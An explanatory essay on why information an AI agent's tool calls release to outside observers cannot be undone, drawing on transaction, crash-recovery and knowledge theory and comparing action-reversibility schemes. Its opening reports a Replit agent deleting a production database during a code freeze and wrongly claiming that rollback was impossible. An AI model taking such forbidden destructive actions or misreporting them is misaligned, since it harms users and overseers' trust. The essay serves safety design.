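# Information release as the limit of undo for AI agent actions

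## Undo in software, and the messages it cannot recall

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through other software. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and the program passes it to a file system, search engine or mail server and returns the result. Many tool calls change state, the stored data that a system can read and write, such as files, database rows and settings. Many also send information to someone. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent that does both in one short task. The agent creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer, using several independent services.

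Agents make mistakes, and many safety designs rely on undoing them afterwards. This can work well for stored data. In July 2025 an agent of the software company Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, then told him that a rollback was impossible. He ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. *Remediation* (Vanlightly, 2025) describes this case and another in which a user's files were lost. Gemini CLI, a command-line agent from Google, ran a command to create a folder, which failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them.

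A backup would have saved those files, but it can't undo another of Vanlightly's examples, an email that the wrong recipient has already read. Reading the email is an information release, an event through which an observer learns something. An observer here is any person, service or program that receives information from an action, can keep it, and is outside what the system can restore. Information release limits undo, and engineers ran into versions of that limit decades before AI agents existed.

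### Three kinds of undo

The simplest way to undo changes is to restore a saved copy. A checkpoint is a saved copy of state, or of the agent's own context (the text the model works from), from which execution can resume. Restoring a checkpoint is the simplest kind of rollback, which returns state to an earlier recorded version. The AI company Anthropic offers this to people who build agents with its software. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, the software backs up a file just before the agent changes it with an editing tool, and each prompt that starts a new turn marks a point the user can return to. Rewinding restores the old files on disk but leaves the conversation unchanged, so the model's context still contains what it read and wrote in the meantime.

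Databases undo work in smaller units called transactions. A transaction groups related actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes the usual mechanism, a log. For each change, the system writes a log entry with the old and new values. It aborts a transaction by restoring the old values from these entries, and commits one by writing a commit record to the log. An effect becomes permanent or visible outside the system at commit, and after that, in Gray's model, only another transaction can alter what the first one did.

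An aborted database transaction leaves no trace mainly because of locks, rather than the log. The locks prevent other transactions from reading what a transaction has written until it commits. Without them, transaction B could read a value written by transaction A before A aborts. Undoing A would then mean undoing B as well, and B might already have committed.

A task can reasonably hold locks for a second or two, but one that holds them for days brings everyone else's work to a halt. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem by splitting a long task, called a saga, into small transactions that each commit at once, so other work can proceed between them. Each step has a compensating action, a new action meant to offset it if a later step fails, as a refund offsets a charge. If steps T1, T2 and T3 have committed and T4 fails, the system runs their compensating actions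 in reverse order, C3, then C2, then C1. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or the compensating actions "amend a partial execution".

"Amend" is weaker than "undo" because a compensating transaction semantically undoes a step but need not return the database to its earlier state. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, a later account of the method, gives the example of a trip in which the system cancels the car and the flight if the hotel booking fails. The saga also gives up the isolation that made the abort clean. Its early steps are visible as soon as they commit, possibly long before anyone knows whether the last one will succeed.

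### A bookshop order that fails

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace's survey of the theory of compensation, uses an online bookshop as an example. When an order comes in, the shop's system checks that the books are in stock and lowers the stock count. Staff then pack the books while, in parallel, the system charges the customer's bank account. When both have succeeded, the system arranges a courier.

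As each step completes, the system adds the matching compensating action to a list in case it is needed. Charging the customer adds a refund, packing the order adds unpacking, and lowering the stock count adds a single entry to raise the count again and email the customer that the order has failed. If the courier booking succeeds, the system discards the list.

If the order does not go through, the system works backwards. It refunds the customer while staff unpack the books. It raises the stock count and sends the email only after both are done, because if the unpacking went wrong, the system would be advertising books that nobody can sell. If a compensating action fails, the system alerts a human operator.

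After the compensation, the books are back on the shelf, the stock count is right, and the customer has the money back, perhaps less a fee. Colombo and Pace point out that even without a fee, an account with a transfer out and a transfer back differs from one with no transfers at all. The bank statement shows both. The compensation also sent the customer an email. The shop can send another, but it can't make the customer forget the first.

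In a variant of the story, the customer cancels when the courier already has the parcel. The system then checks whether the shipment can still be stopped and, if it cannot, sends an apology. By that point the system can no longer compensate for the shipment, so it explains instead. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. They write that removing a draft can restore a document to its earlier condition, but deleting a record cannot retract a message that has already arrived.

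### Gray's real actions

The idea of compensation is older than sagas. Colombo and Pace trace it to work by Davies in 1973, and Gray had put together most of its elements in 1981. He took the transaction from contract law, where parties negotiate, make a deal, and can then adjust it only by making further deals. He noted that bookkeepers follow a similar rule, correcting an error by annotating it and adding a compensating entry, never by altering the books.

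Gray sorted actions by what a system must do about them when a transaction aborts. An *unprotected* action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. A *protected* action, such as an ordinary database update, is one the system can and must undo. A *real* action is one nobody can undo. His examples are operating cash dispensers or airplane wings and committing a transaction. He illustrated the difference with the Labyrinth. Theseus undid his entry by following back out the string he had unrolled on his way in, but this did not undo the death of the Minotaur, which Gray noted was not a protected object.

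His rule for real actions was to defer them until commit. To dispense cash, for example, the system writes the intended action to the log, finishes everything that might still fail, commits, and only then dispenses the cash. Each deferred action carries a number so that if the machine crashes and works through the log again, it can recognise and discard repeats.

Gray's paper is an awkward authority for the claim that messages cannot be undone, because it lists conventional message operations among the protected actions and the transmission of intermediate messages among the unprotected ones. Gray seems to have had in mind messages between transactions that the system controls. He writes that if one transaction has read a message from another that then aborts, the system has to undo the transaction that read it too. The system cannot do this to a customer who has read an email, so by Gray's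 own definition a received email belongs in the same category as dispensed cash.

Gray also saw that deferral would not work for a long task. His example was a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a client, each in a separate transaction with a different company. If the client cancels, the travel agent cannot abort the airline's transaction and can only run another one that cancels the reservation. Gray proposed that each completed step should record the name and details of its compensating transaction in a log that users can read. This is very nearly the saga, which appeared six years later. He suggested that if all else failed, the compensating transaction might just send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

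### The output commit problem

Research on crash recovery also reached this limit. Suppose several processes, perhaps on different machines, work on one computation and exchange messages, and each saves checkpoints from time to time. One of them crashes and restarts from its last checkpoint, which dates from before it sent a certain message. The receiver now holds a message that the sender's restored state has no record of sending. To make the two consistent, the receiver has to roll back as well, to a point before the message arrived. Any process that received a message from the receiver in the meantime may then have to roll back too. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes how this cascade, called the domino effect, can run all the way back to the start of the computation.

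A cascade of rollbacks inside the system takes time and discards work, but it cannot extend past the system's edge. A printer cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore model everything beyond the edge as a single "outside world process" that cannot roll back. The edge is the rollback boundary, which separates what a system can restore by itself from everything else.

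The difficulty at this boundary is called the output commit problem, which the survey credits to a 1985 article by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. Before a system sends any output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails later. Otherwise it might crash, restart from an earlier point, take a different path, and contradict the output it has already sent.

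Strom and Yemini's patent on their method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, illustrates the rule with a printer. Unit I processes an input and sends a message to unit II, which processes the message and produces a line to print. Unit II has saved its own input to disk, but unit I's input is still only in memory. If the line were printed now and unit I then crashed, that input could be lost, and the printed line would depend on an event the recovered system has no record of. So unit II holds the line back. Every message carries a list of the earlier inputs it depends on, and the system releases the line to the printer once its records show that every input on the list has been saved to disk.

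The patent makes an exception for a receiver that can cooperate. If the receiver is a database that can wait for a final decision, the system may send it uncommitted output early and later signal it to commit or abort. On this account, the rollback boundary depends on whether the receiver can discard a message on request, rather than on how the machines are connected. A database can do this, but a person who has already read the message cannot.

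In this literature, a system recovers correctly if its internal state is consistent with its visible behavior before the failure, in wording the survey takes from Strom and Yemini. Recovery cannot change what the outside world has already seen, so it has to adjust the internal state to match.

Stream processing systems, which compute results continuously from incoming data, still have this problem. Fragkoulis, Carbone and colleagues (2020) state in *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* that such a system can restore its state to a consistent snapshot but generally cannot roll back output it has published. They worry that a system may send the same result twice after it restarts. Waiting to send results prevents this but slows replies. In the strictest setting of Apache Flink, a widely used stream processing system, clients get their replies only after the system has saved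 them in a snapshot or an equivalent store. *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) finds this too slow for quick transactions. Its own system, Styx, checks after a crash which replies have already gone out and does not send those again.

All of these mechanisms guard against crashes. Elnozahy and colleagues' survey covers only processes that fail by stopping, not those that keep running and do the wrong thing. An output commit protocol doesn't check whether the output should be sent. If an agent wrote an email to the wrong customer, a flawless implementation would make the state that produced the email recoverable and then send exactly one copy. Gray's deferral helps a little more, because a program can still abort a transaction before commit if someone has written a check that catches the bad data.

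Crash recovery has limits even for ordinary software faults. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) studies two rules that a recovery system must follow. It must save a program's work before a user sees output that depends on it, and it must not save a state from which the program is bound to crash again. The rules conflicted for more than 90 percent of application faults and for 3 to 15 percent of operating system faults. I would call an agent's misjudgement a harder case still, but the comparison is loose because a misjudgement may not cause a crash, and so may not trigger recovery.

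### An outage and four tool calls

An agent handling an outage for a company might make four tool calls. It edits a configuration file that it thinks caused the outage. It searches the web for the text of the error message. It posts a summary of the logs to a chat channel that outside contractors read, and the summary happens to include an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it use a service in the company's name. Finally, it emails a customer and promises a refund.

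An engineer then decides that the agent has gone wrong and restores the checkpoint from before the first call. The configuration file returns to its earlier version. The restore does not reverse the other three actions: the search engine has received the error text, the contractors could see the key, and the customer has a written promise. Deleting the post or sending a second email would add a new action without undoing the old one. The claim that no later action can remove what an observer has learned needs a separate proof.

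Checkpoints in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore a configuration file only if the agent changed it with its file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding will not undo changes the agent made with shell commands, which are a common way to fix a server.

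## Why a later action cannot remove what an observer has learned

When the engineer in the outage example restores a checkpoint, the restore acts only on the company's stored data. If *s* is everything inside the rollback boundary and *o* is what an observer outside it has recorded, the whole situation is the pair (*s*, *o*). An undo operation *u* replaces *s* with an earlier state *u*(*s*), so (*s*, *o*) becomes (*u*(*s*), *o*). The observer's record stays the same however many such operations the engineer runs.

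If the company emails the customer again to withdraw the refund, and she keeps her mail, her record only gets longer.

This argument can fail only if one of its premises is false. The premises are that something reached the observer, that the observer is outside the boundary, and that the observer keeps what arrived.

### Ghost tool calls

In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) state the argument as a formal proposition about agents that make tool calls speculatively. To save time, some agent software issues likely next calls before the model has decided whether it needs them, and discards the results it doesn't use. A ghost tool call is a discarded call that an outsider could observe.

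In a worked example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a user asks about the penalty for breaking a lease early. Within a quarter of a second, the software guesses what it might need and sends out a search on tenants' rights, a search for available apartments nearby, and a request to another service for current personal loan rates. The answer uses only the tenants' rights search. To measure what the guessing revealed, the researchers compare what each observer saw with what it would have seen if the software had made only the calls it used. The difference here is the apartment search and the loan request. Anyone who saw both could infer that the user was looking for a new home and pricing a loan, neither of which the user had mentioned.

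Their Proposition 1, "No commit-time erasure", assumes that an observer keeps its observations outside the commit boundary of the software that runs the agent. Under this assumption, if a ghost call reveals anything to the observer when issued, no policy that runs only after the agent has settled on a plan can remove it from what the observer has seen. The proposition follows almost directly from the assumption. It does not cover an observer that deletes its logs every night.

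The same reasoning applies whether or not the call is a guess. If an agent fully intends to post a log summary to a chat channel, the summary reaches its readers in the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that observations, unlike changes to state, can be controlled only before the call goes out. In their experiments, scrubbing the record afterwards did not remove an adversary's inferences.

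### A set of possibilities that only shrinks

Logicians describe knowledge as the set of possibilities that an observer cannot rule out, whether the information is stored in a search provider's log or only in the memory of someone who has read an email. Halpern and O'Neill (2018) use a standard version of this idea in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*. A *run* is one complete possible history of events. At each moment in a run, every participant has a *local state* that contains all the information available to that participant. An observer considers possible every point in every run at which her local state would be the same as it is now, and she knows a fact if it holds at all of those points.

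An observer has *perfect recall* if her current local state encodes the whole sequence of her earlier ones. Halpern and O'Neill state that if an observer with perfect recall considers a run possible now, she also considered it possible at every earlier time. This matters for undo because events can only remove runs from the set she considers possible, so no later action can restore a run she has excluded.

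Van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015), in *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, prove this in one line for an observer who knows a program's code and watches its output. If the program could not have produced the outputs so far from a certain input, it could not have produced those outputs followed by one more from that input either. Any input the observer could rule out before the new output therefore stays ruled out after it, even if the new output is an apology or a request to disregard the last message. A retraction adds to a history in which the message was sent, so it cannot make the histories without that message possible again.

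This result concerns facts about the past. The contractors who saw the API key will still know what it was that day after the company replaces it, although the old key will no longer be useful to them.

An old observation can also reveal more when combined with new ones. Ahmadian and Balliu's *Dynamic Policies Revisited* describes a program that shows Eve the average of Alice's and Bob's salaries while both of them allow it. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve only Bob's salary. Each output looks harmless under the rules in force when it appeared, but if the average was 50,000 and Bob earns 40,000, Eve can now work out that Alice earns 60,000.

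Researchers disagree about what a security rule should do when someone revokes access that an observer has already used. Van Delft and colleagues point out that if the rule limits everything the observer knows, every future revocation applies backwards, and nobody could ever have used the earlier permission. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, therefore limit only what the observer learns from each new output. Ahmadian and Balliu object that this accepts policy changes that contradict the assumption about the observer's memory. They call it "meaningless" to restrict access to information that an observer with perfect recall already has, and their definition disallows such a change. Both sides assume that the revocation leaves her knowledge unchanged.

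### Eight customers and three bits

Suppose an outsider knows that one of a company's eight customers has missed a payment and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. Eight possibilities at 1/8 each give 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find the customer. The company's agent then mistakenly sends the outsider an email saying that customer 5 has missed a payment. If the outsider trusts the email completely, only one possibility remains, so the entropy falls to zero and the email has released 3 bits.

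The company follows up with "Please disregard our last message." It would have sent the same words whichever customer the first email had named, so they give the outsider no reason to reconsider the seven customers already ruled out. The outsider's set still contains only customer 5, and the company has recovered none of the three bits.

Entropy agrees with the count of possibilities here, but it does not always. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a secret with three possible values, to which an observer gives probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program's output rules out the likely value and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. The number of possible values falls from three to two, but the entropy rises from about 0.67 bits to 1. Subtracting the new entropy from the old would suggest that the observer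 learned about minus a third of a bit. So an observer being less sure after a correction doesn't show that the correction removed any information.

### Believing a claim and knowing that someone made it

Possibility sets work well for facts an observer is certain of, such as that an email arrived, but less well for the email's content, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent emails a supplier that the company will cancel its contract. Before the email, the supplier thought the probability of cancellation was 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. It also thinks such an email is nine times as likely to arrive if the company will cancel as if it won't. Using Bayes' rule, the supplier multiplies its odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, and gets odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

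If the claim was false, the company can send a correction. If the correction is as credible as the original email, it is nine times as likely to arrive when no cancellation is coming as when one is. The supplier then divides the odds by nine, which returns them to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. The correction has completely offset the email's effect on the supplier's belief in the cancellation. A more credible correction, with a ratio of 81, would lower the probability to 0.1, below where it started.

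A correction cannot remove the supplier's knowledge that the company announced a cancellation. The supplier was certain of the announcement once the email arrived, and a correction that mentions the email confirms it. The supplier may reasonably wonder whether someone at the company has been discussing a cancellation, or whether the company's agent can be trusted to send email.

The "equally credible" condition is also hard to meet, because the supplier judges the correction in light of the first email. A company that had accidentally revealed a real plan would have an obvious motive to deny it. If the supplier thinks the company would be just as likely to send the denial whether or not the plan was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.9.

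Now suppose the claim is true and the agent has leaked a real plan. Returning the supplier's probability of a cancellation to 0.5 still takes a message that the supplier considers nine times as likely if no cancellation is coming as if one is. Since one is coming, the company would have to mislead the supplier. A denial would be a lie, and it would work only if the supplier believed it. An honest request to keep the email confidential would probably raise the probability above 0.9.

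Correcting a false claim differs from retracting a true one because the certainty of a belief is separate from its accuracy. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, illustrates this with a password. An attacker has heard from a usually reliable informant that the password is A, so he gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. He tries A, it fails, and he now gives B and C 0.5 each. He is much less certain than he was, but if the password is C, the probability he gives to the truth has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. The failed attempt gave him about 5.6 bits of information, measured by how far his belief moved towards the truth. Correcting a false claim likewise makes the observer's belief more accurate, but restoring doubt about a true one would make it less accurate, so an honest sender can do little to restore that doubt.

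Clarkson and colleagues also show that deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, cannot produce misinformation. If the observer knows the program, she never has reason to rule out the true secret, because it leads to the output she sees. She can rule out any false candidates that would have led to a different output, which leaves more probability for the rest. Her belief in the truth can therefore rise or stay the same, but it can fall only if the sender involves chance or behaves in a way she has misjudged, as a successful liar does.

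### What an exact undo of a message would take

Computer scientists have also worked out what it would mean to undo communication exactly. They use process calculi, small formal languages for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Danos and Krivine (2004), in *Reversible Communicating Systems*, designed one whose programs can run backwards as well as forwards. The programs can undo independent steps in any order, but they can undo an action only after undoing every action that depends on it. *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* (2016) describes this rule, known as causal-consistent reversibility.

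In Danos and Krivine's language, sending and receiving a message are a single step, which both programs undo together. Email is different because the sender has finished before the recipient looks. In *On Asynchrony and Reversibility in CCS*, Melgratti, Mezzina and Pinna (2026) treat sending and receiving as separate steps. A message in transit carries a label, or key, that identifies the sending step. When another program receives the message, it gains a second key that identifies the receiving step.

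A message with only the sender's key is still in transit, so the sender can withdraw it once it has reversed whatever it did next. If the message also has the receiver's key, the sender cannot withdraw it alone. The receiver must first reverse everything it did as a result of the message, then reverse the receipt, which puts the message back in transit.

Suppose the customer who was promised a refund reads the agent's email and drops a complaint to her bank, and the bank closes the case. An exact undo would have to start with the bank, which would reopen the case as if it had never closed it. The customer would then restore her complaint and forget having read the email, and finally the company would unsend it. The company controls only that last step. Crash recovery has a similar cascade, called the domino effect, but there, all the processes that have to roll back are machines with checkpoints.

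Every step in the calculus has an exact inverse, because the system keeps the history needed to reverse it. So the calculus doesn't prove that people cannot unread an email, but it does show how many others would have to take part before a sender could claim to have undone a message.

A program that can go back completely may still have good reason to keep information from the work it undoes. The programs in *Reversible Communicating Processes* (2016) can abandon one line of work, return to an earlier point and use the results of the first attempt to choose a different direction. This is useful for an agent trying several solutions. Anthropic's file rewinding can serve the same purpose, because the agent keeps what it learned on the abandoned path.

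### When the limit does not bind

Each premise of the argument can fail, and where one does, an undo may be complete.

A company can simply delete a message that is still in its own outbox, because no one has received it. If an email is unopened in the recipient's inbox, she has learned nothing yet, but her mail provider already has a copy. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a network operator can see a message's destination, timing and size even when encryption hides the text. If the company manages to recall the email before she reads it, it undoes the release to her but not to the mail provider or the network operator.

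**The receiver forgets.** Possibilities that an observer had excluded can return when she forgets. Perfect recall is an idealisation. It generally requires an unlimited number of distinct local states, according to *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, and Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, calls imperfect recall the norm for both people and computers. The table shows how many customers the outsider still considers possible after each message, first with perfect memory and then with memory of only the latest message.

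| Latest message from the company | Remembers everything | Remembers only the latest message |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 8 |
| "Customer 5 has missed a payment." | 1 | 1 |
| "Please disregard our last message." | 1 | 8 |
| "We should not have told you about customer 5." | 1 | 1 |

For the forgetful outsider, the retraction in the third row appears to work, though any message that named nobody would have worked as well. The apology in the last row then releases the same three bits again. Askarov and Chong introduced forgetful observers into security theory because of repeats like this one. Someone who remembers a secret learns nothing new from a program that keeps printing it after permission has ended, and van Delft and colleagues describe the odd result that a system can be secure against an observer who never forgets but insecure against one who does.

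However, the company can't rely on this exception, because it usually has no way to make an outsider forget the message or to check that she has. She may also have already acted on it or passed it on.

**The receiver is inside the boundary.** Suppose one of a company's agents sends a wrong instruction to another, and the company can restore both agents' contexts, memories and files. If the company returns both agents to a point before the message, the second agent has no trace of it. *Checkpoint-Based Rollback Recovery in Session-Based Programming* (Mezzina, Tiezzi and Yoshida, 2023) presents a language for this kind of joint rollback. Two programs communicate in a session, either can commit, and when one rolls back, both return to their last checkpoints.

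A commit by one side can stop the other side from undoing a choice. In an example from Mezzina and colleagues, a user of a video service saves a checkpoint after seeing the price and then chooses high definition. If the service commits after that choice, it replaces her checkpoint with a later one, and she can no longer roll back to change the quality. The researchers therefore check the two programs against each other before running them.

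Their language also forbids a program to open another session while one is in progress, so a rollback never needs to reach a third party. Agents with internet access have no such guarantee. If the second agent has already run a web search because of the wrong instruction, the search engine is now an observer, and restoring the agent doesn't affect it. The language model may also be outside the boundary. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the model's provider as trusted but acknowledge that a remote provider can see the user's input and the candidate calls before any privacy check runs. If both agents use a model that another company hosts, that company has received the instruction too.

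**The content was already known.** If the outsider already knew that customer 5 had missed a payment, the email reveals nothing new about the customer, so there is nothing about the customer to undo. The same is true if the message would have been identical whichever customer had missed a payment, which is roughly what the security property noninterference requires of a system's outputs. Even then, the outsider learns that the company sent the message and when, which may matter more than the content. For example, a supplier that has long suspected a cancellation learns something new when the company confirms it.

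### In what sense the limit is irreducible

Neither a restore nor a further message can remove new information that an observer outside the boundary has received and kept. Better rollback software can restore more of what is inside the boundary, and do it faster and more reliably, but it cannot change this limit.

Neither the amount released nor the harm that follows is fixed. The correction to the supplier lowered belief in a false claim from 0.9 back to 0.5. An email that placed the late payer among the first four customers would have released one bit instead of three. A company can also choose a receiving agent that it can restore. But it has to choose the wording and the receiver before sending the message, and afterwards it can only add to what the observer has.

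## Which agent actions change state and which inform others

A company can choose a message's wording and receiver in advance only if it knows which tool calls send messages. Tool names don't reliably show this. A web search sends the query to another company's server, even though its name suggests that it only reads. Deleting a calendar event changes the calendar, but many calendar services also email everyone on the guest list.

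A call has a stateful effect if it changes stored data, and an observational effect if it changes what an observer knows or can infer. A call can have either effect, both or neither.

| | No observer learns anything | An observer learns something |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored data stays the same** | Adding up a column of figures on the company's own computer | Searching the web for the text of an error message |
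| **Stored data changes** | Editing a private file | Emailing a customer; booking a room in a calendar that other firms in the building can see |

Restoring a checkpoint fully reverses the private file edit, but for the email and the booking it reverses only the change of state, not the release of information. The company can free the room, but if the agent called the booking "Redundancy planning", the neighbours may have read that. The web search leaves nothing to restore, so a record of state changes would not show that the query had left the company.

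A search changes stored data, because the search engine logs the query, but the first question excludes the observer's own record of what it received. Otherwise every observational effect would also count as stateful, and the top right cell would be empty.

A call's place in the table also depends on the setup. Calculating a sum releases information if the agent uses an online calculator, and so does editing a file if the folder synchronises with a client's computer.

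Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts 177,436 published tools into *perception* tools that read data, *reasoning* tools that analyse it and *action* tools that modify something outside the agent. This is close to sorting them by whether they change state. Agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which programs called servers offer tools. Web search counts as perception, while file editing and sending email both count as action. Stein estimates from downloads that action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026, but does not observe whether agents called the tools. The rise suggests that agents are changing more things. It is weak evidence of whether they are informing more people, because the action group includes private edits and the perception group includes searches.

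General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. These tools are hard to classify because the same mouse click can save a private draft or send it. Each call therefore has to be classified separately, based on its arguments and setting.

### Notifications that the agent did not write

Suppose an agent tidying a manager's calendar cancels a meeting about renewing a supplier's contract. The agent's request contains no message and names no recipient, but the calendar service removes the event, writes a cancellation notice and sends it to every invitee. The supplier may infer from the notice that the company has decided against renewal. Restoring the event returns the calendar to its earlier state, but the supplier still knows about the cancellation, and the service may send a second round of notices about the restored meeting.

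Other shared services work similarly. Closing a support ticket may email the customer who opened it, and proposing a code change may alert everyone who follows the project. These releases are easy to miss because the tool's description covers only the ticket or the code.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes of reversibility. It puts any call meant to deliver content to outsiders in the most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. If a call sends a notice only incidentally, its class depends on whether the state change can be recovered. Cancelling the meeting could therefore count as restorable, while an email telling the supplier about the cancellation would count as irreversible.

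The rule is practical because an approval system that counted every notification would interrupt people constantly. But it classifies a call by its purpose, even though the supplier learns the same thing whatever the purpose. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible notification would give higher ratings. If a service lets the caller turn notifications off, the agent can cancel the meeting without releasing the information, but only if someone has thought of this before the call.

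### Five classes and three requirements

Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe what happens if a call succeeds as requested:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | No external state changes within the declared boundary | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent's side can put the earlier state back, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
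| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or anything else beyond recall and compensation | Never act alone |

If a call has several effects, the most severe one sets the class. A tool that the system does not recognise gets R4.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The first two concern stored data, and the third concerns observers. An edit to a public web page can meet the first two if the page has a full version history and the editor is free to revert, but fail the third because people read the page before the edit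 was reverted.

Undoing an agent's action can also erase a colleague's later work. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The restore erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. So even a plain file edit is safely reversible only until someone builds on it.

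Class R4 mixes two problems that call for different precautions. If an agent overwrites the only copy of a file, the loss is permanent, but a saved copy would have prevented it. Under the scheme, an operator can lower a private file edit to R1 if there is a confirmed copy and a way to restore it, but cannot lower a disclosure. An operator who sees only the label R4 can't tell whether to make a backup or check the recipient.

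### The same calls under different schemes

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides actions differently. It presents software that decides when an agent's actions become final. The software runs *reversible* actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails. It can delay *bufferable* actions, such as changes held in memory, and discard them without trace. It holds *irreversible-gated* actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the task commits.

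In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. They call an action *idempotent* if it leaves the world unchanged, *reversible* if another action exactly undoes it, *compensable* if a further action makes the result acceptable, and *irreversible* if nothing can do either without intolerable drawbacks.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action for agents in banks and insurers, from reading data to creating further agents, and notes how reversible each one is. Drafts for a person are fully reversible, contacting a customer is "hard to reverse", and moving funds is irreversible.

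The Model Context Protocol has no such classes, but a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The table compares how the schemes treat four calls. A few entries apply a scheme's definitions to a call its designers do not list. The hints are those an honest server would give.

| Scheme | Private file edit | Web fetch | Refundable booking | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Reversible, or bufferable if it can wait | A read, with no effect class | Reversible with a cost | Irreversible-gated |
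| Zhai and colleagues | Reversible | Idempotent | Compensable | Compensable |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R1 with a saved copy, otherwise R4 | R0, or R4 after the agent has read data | R2 if the cost is bounded | R4 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Reversible | Not applicable | Partially reversible | Hard to reverse |
| Protocol hints | Modifies, closed world | Read-only, open world | Modifies, open world | Modifies, open world |

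**Email.** Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, although they agree that the email can't be unsent. Their test is whether the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. If an agent invited a client to lunch at one o'clock and the user now prefers two, a correction may be enough. Atomix, like Waghmare and Sufi, goes further and requires a way to undo or recall the effect itself.

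Zhai and colleagues' model divides the situation into the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the state of the world outside. It doesn't separately represent what the client knows. If the agent attached another client's medical file to the lunch invitation, no correction would make that acceptable, so the email would be irreversible by their own definition. An email's reversibility class depends on what it contains and who gets it, but they assign the class to the tool before the task begins.

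*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) uses a simpler test that classifies email more strictly. An effect is reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside cooperation. A file write is reversible only if it goes through a buffer that the software controls. An email is always irreversible because the software does not control the recipient. This test is close to the rollback boundary, and an engineer can check it without guessing how the recipient will react.

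**Web fetch.** Zhai and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both judge a read by its effect on stored data, and a read has none. Zhai and colleagues also score each task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible, so a research agent that could only search and fetch would get a perfect score even though every query would reach an outsider. Hsu and colleagues mark reads "not applicable" and note that this ignores data leaks and theft through security weaknesses. They record data sensitivity separately and say that it can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent.

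Waghmare and Sufi classify a web fetch, considered alone, as R0. Once the agent has read data in the session, their software raises the fetch to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list, because the requested web address could now contain something the agent has read. In their replay of recorded agent runs, this treatment of web requests accounted for every attack that the software caught and a simple read-or-write rule missed. Metere also separates sending from changing, by requiring an agent's instructions to declare network access to each host as a separate capability.

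**Booking.** The schemes classify bookings in nearly the same way because the test is whether the agent can cancel at a known cost. Mohammadi and colleagues are explicit that this leaves out visibility, since in Atomix, as in a saga, outsiders can see a reversible action before the whole task has succeeded. This hardly matters for a holiday, but it would if a company's agent booked hotel rooms for its lawyers next to the head office of a firm the company secretly hoped to buy.

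The word "idempotent" can also mislead anyone who moves between schemes. In the protocol's hints, it means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. Setting a flag to "on" meets that definition even though it changes stored data, and Zhai and colleagues class this action as reversible. Sending an email through a service that discards duplicates would also meet the definition, but the customer would still have read the first copy.

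### What the protocol's hints leave out

According to the standard's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the four hints indicate whether a tool modifies anything, whether a modification is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities. If a server leaves the hints blank, the client (the program that runs the agent) should assume the worst on all four.

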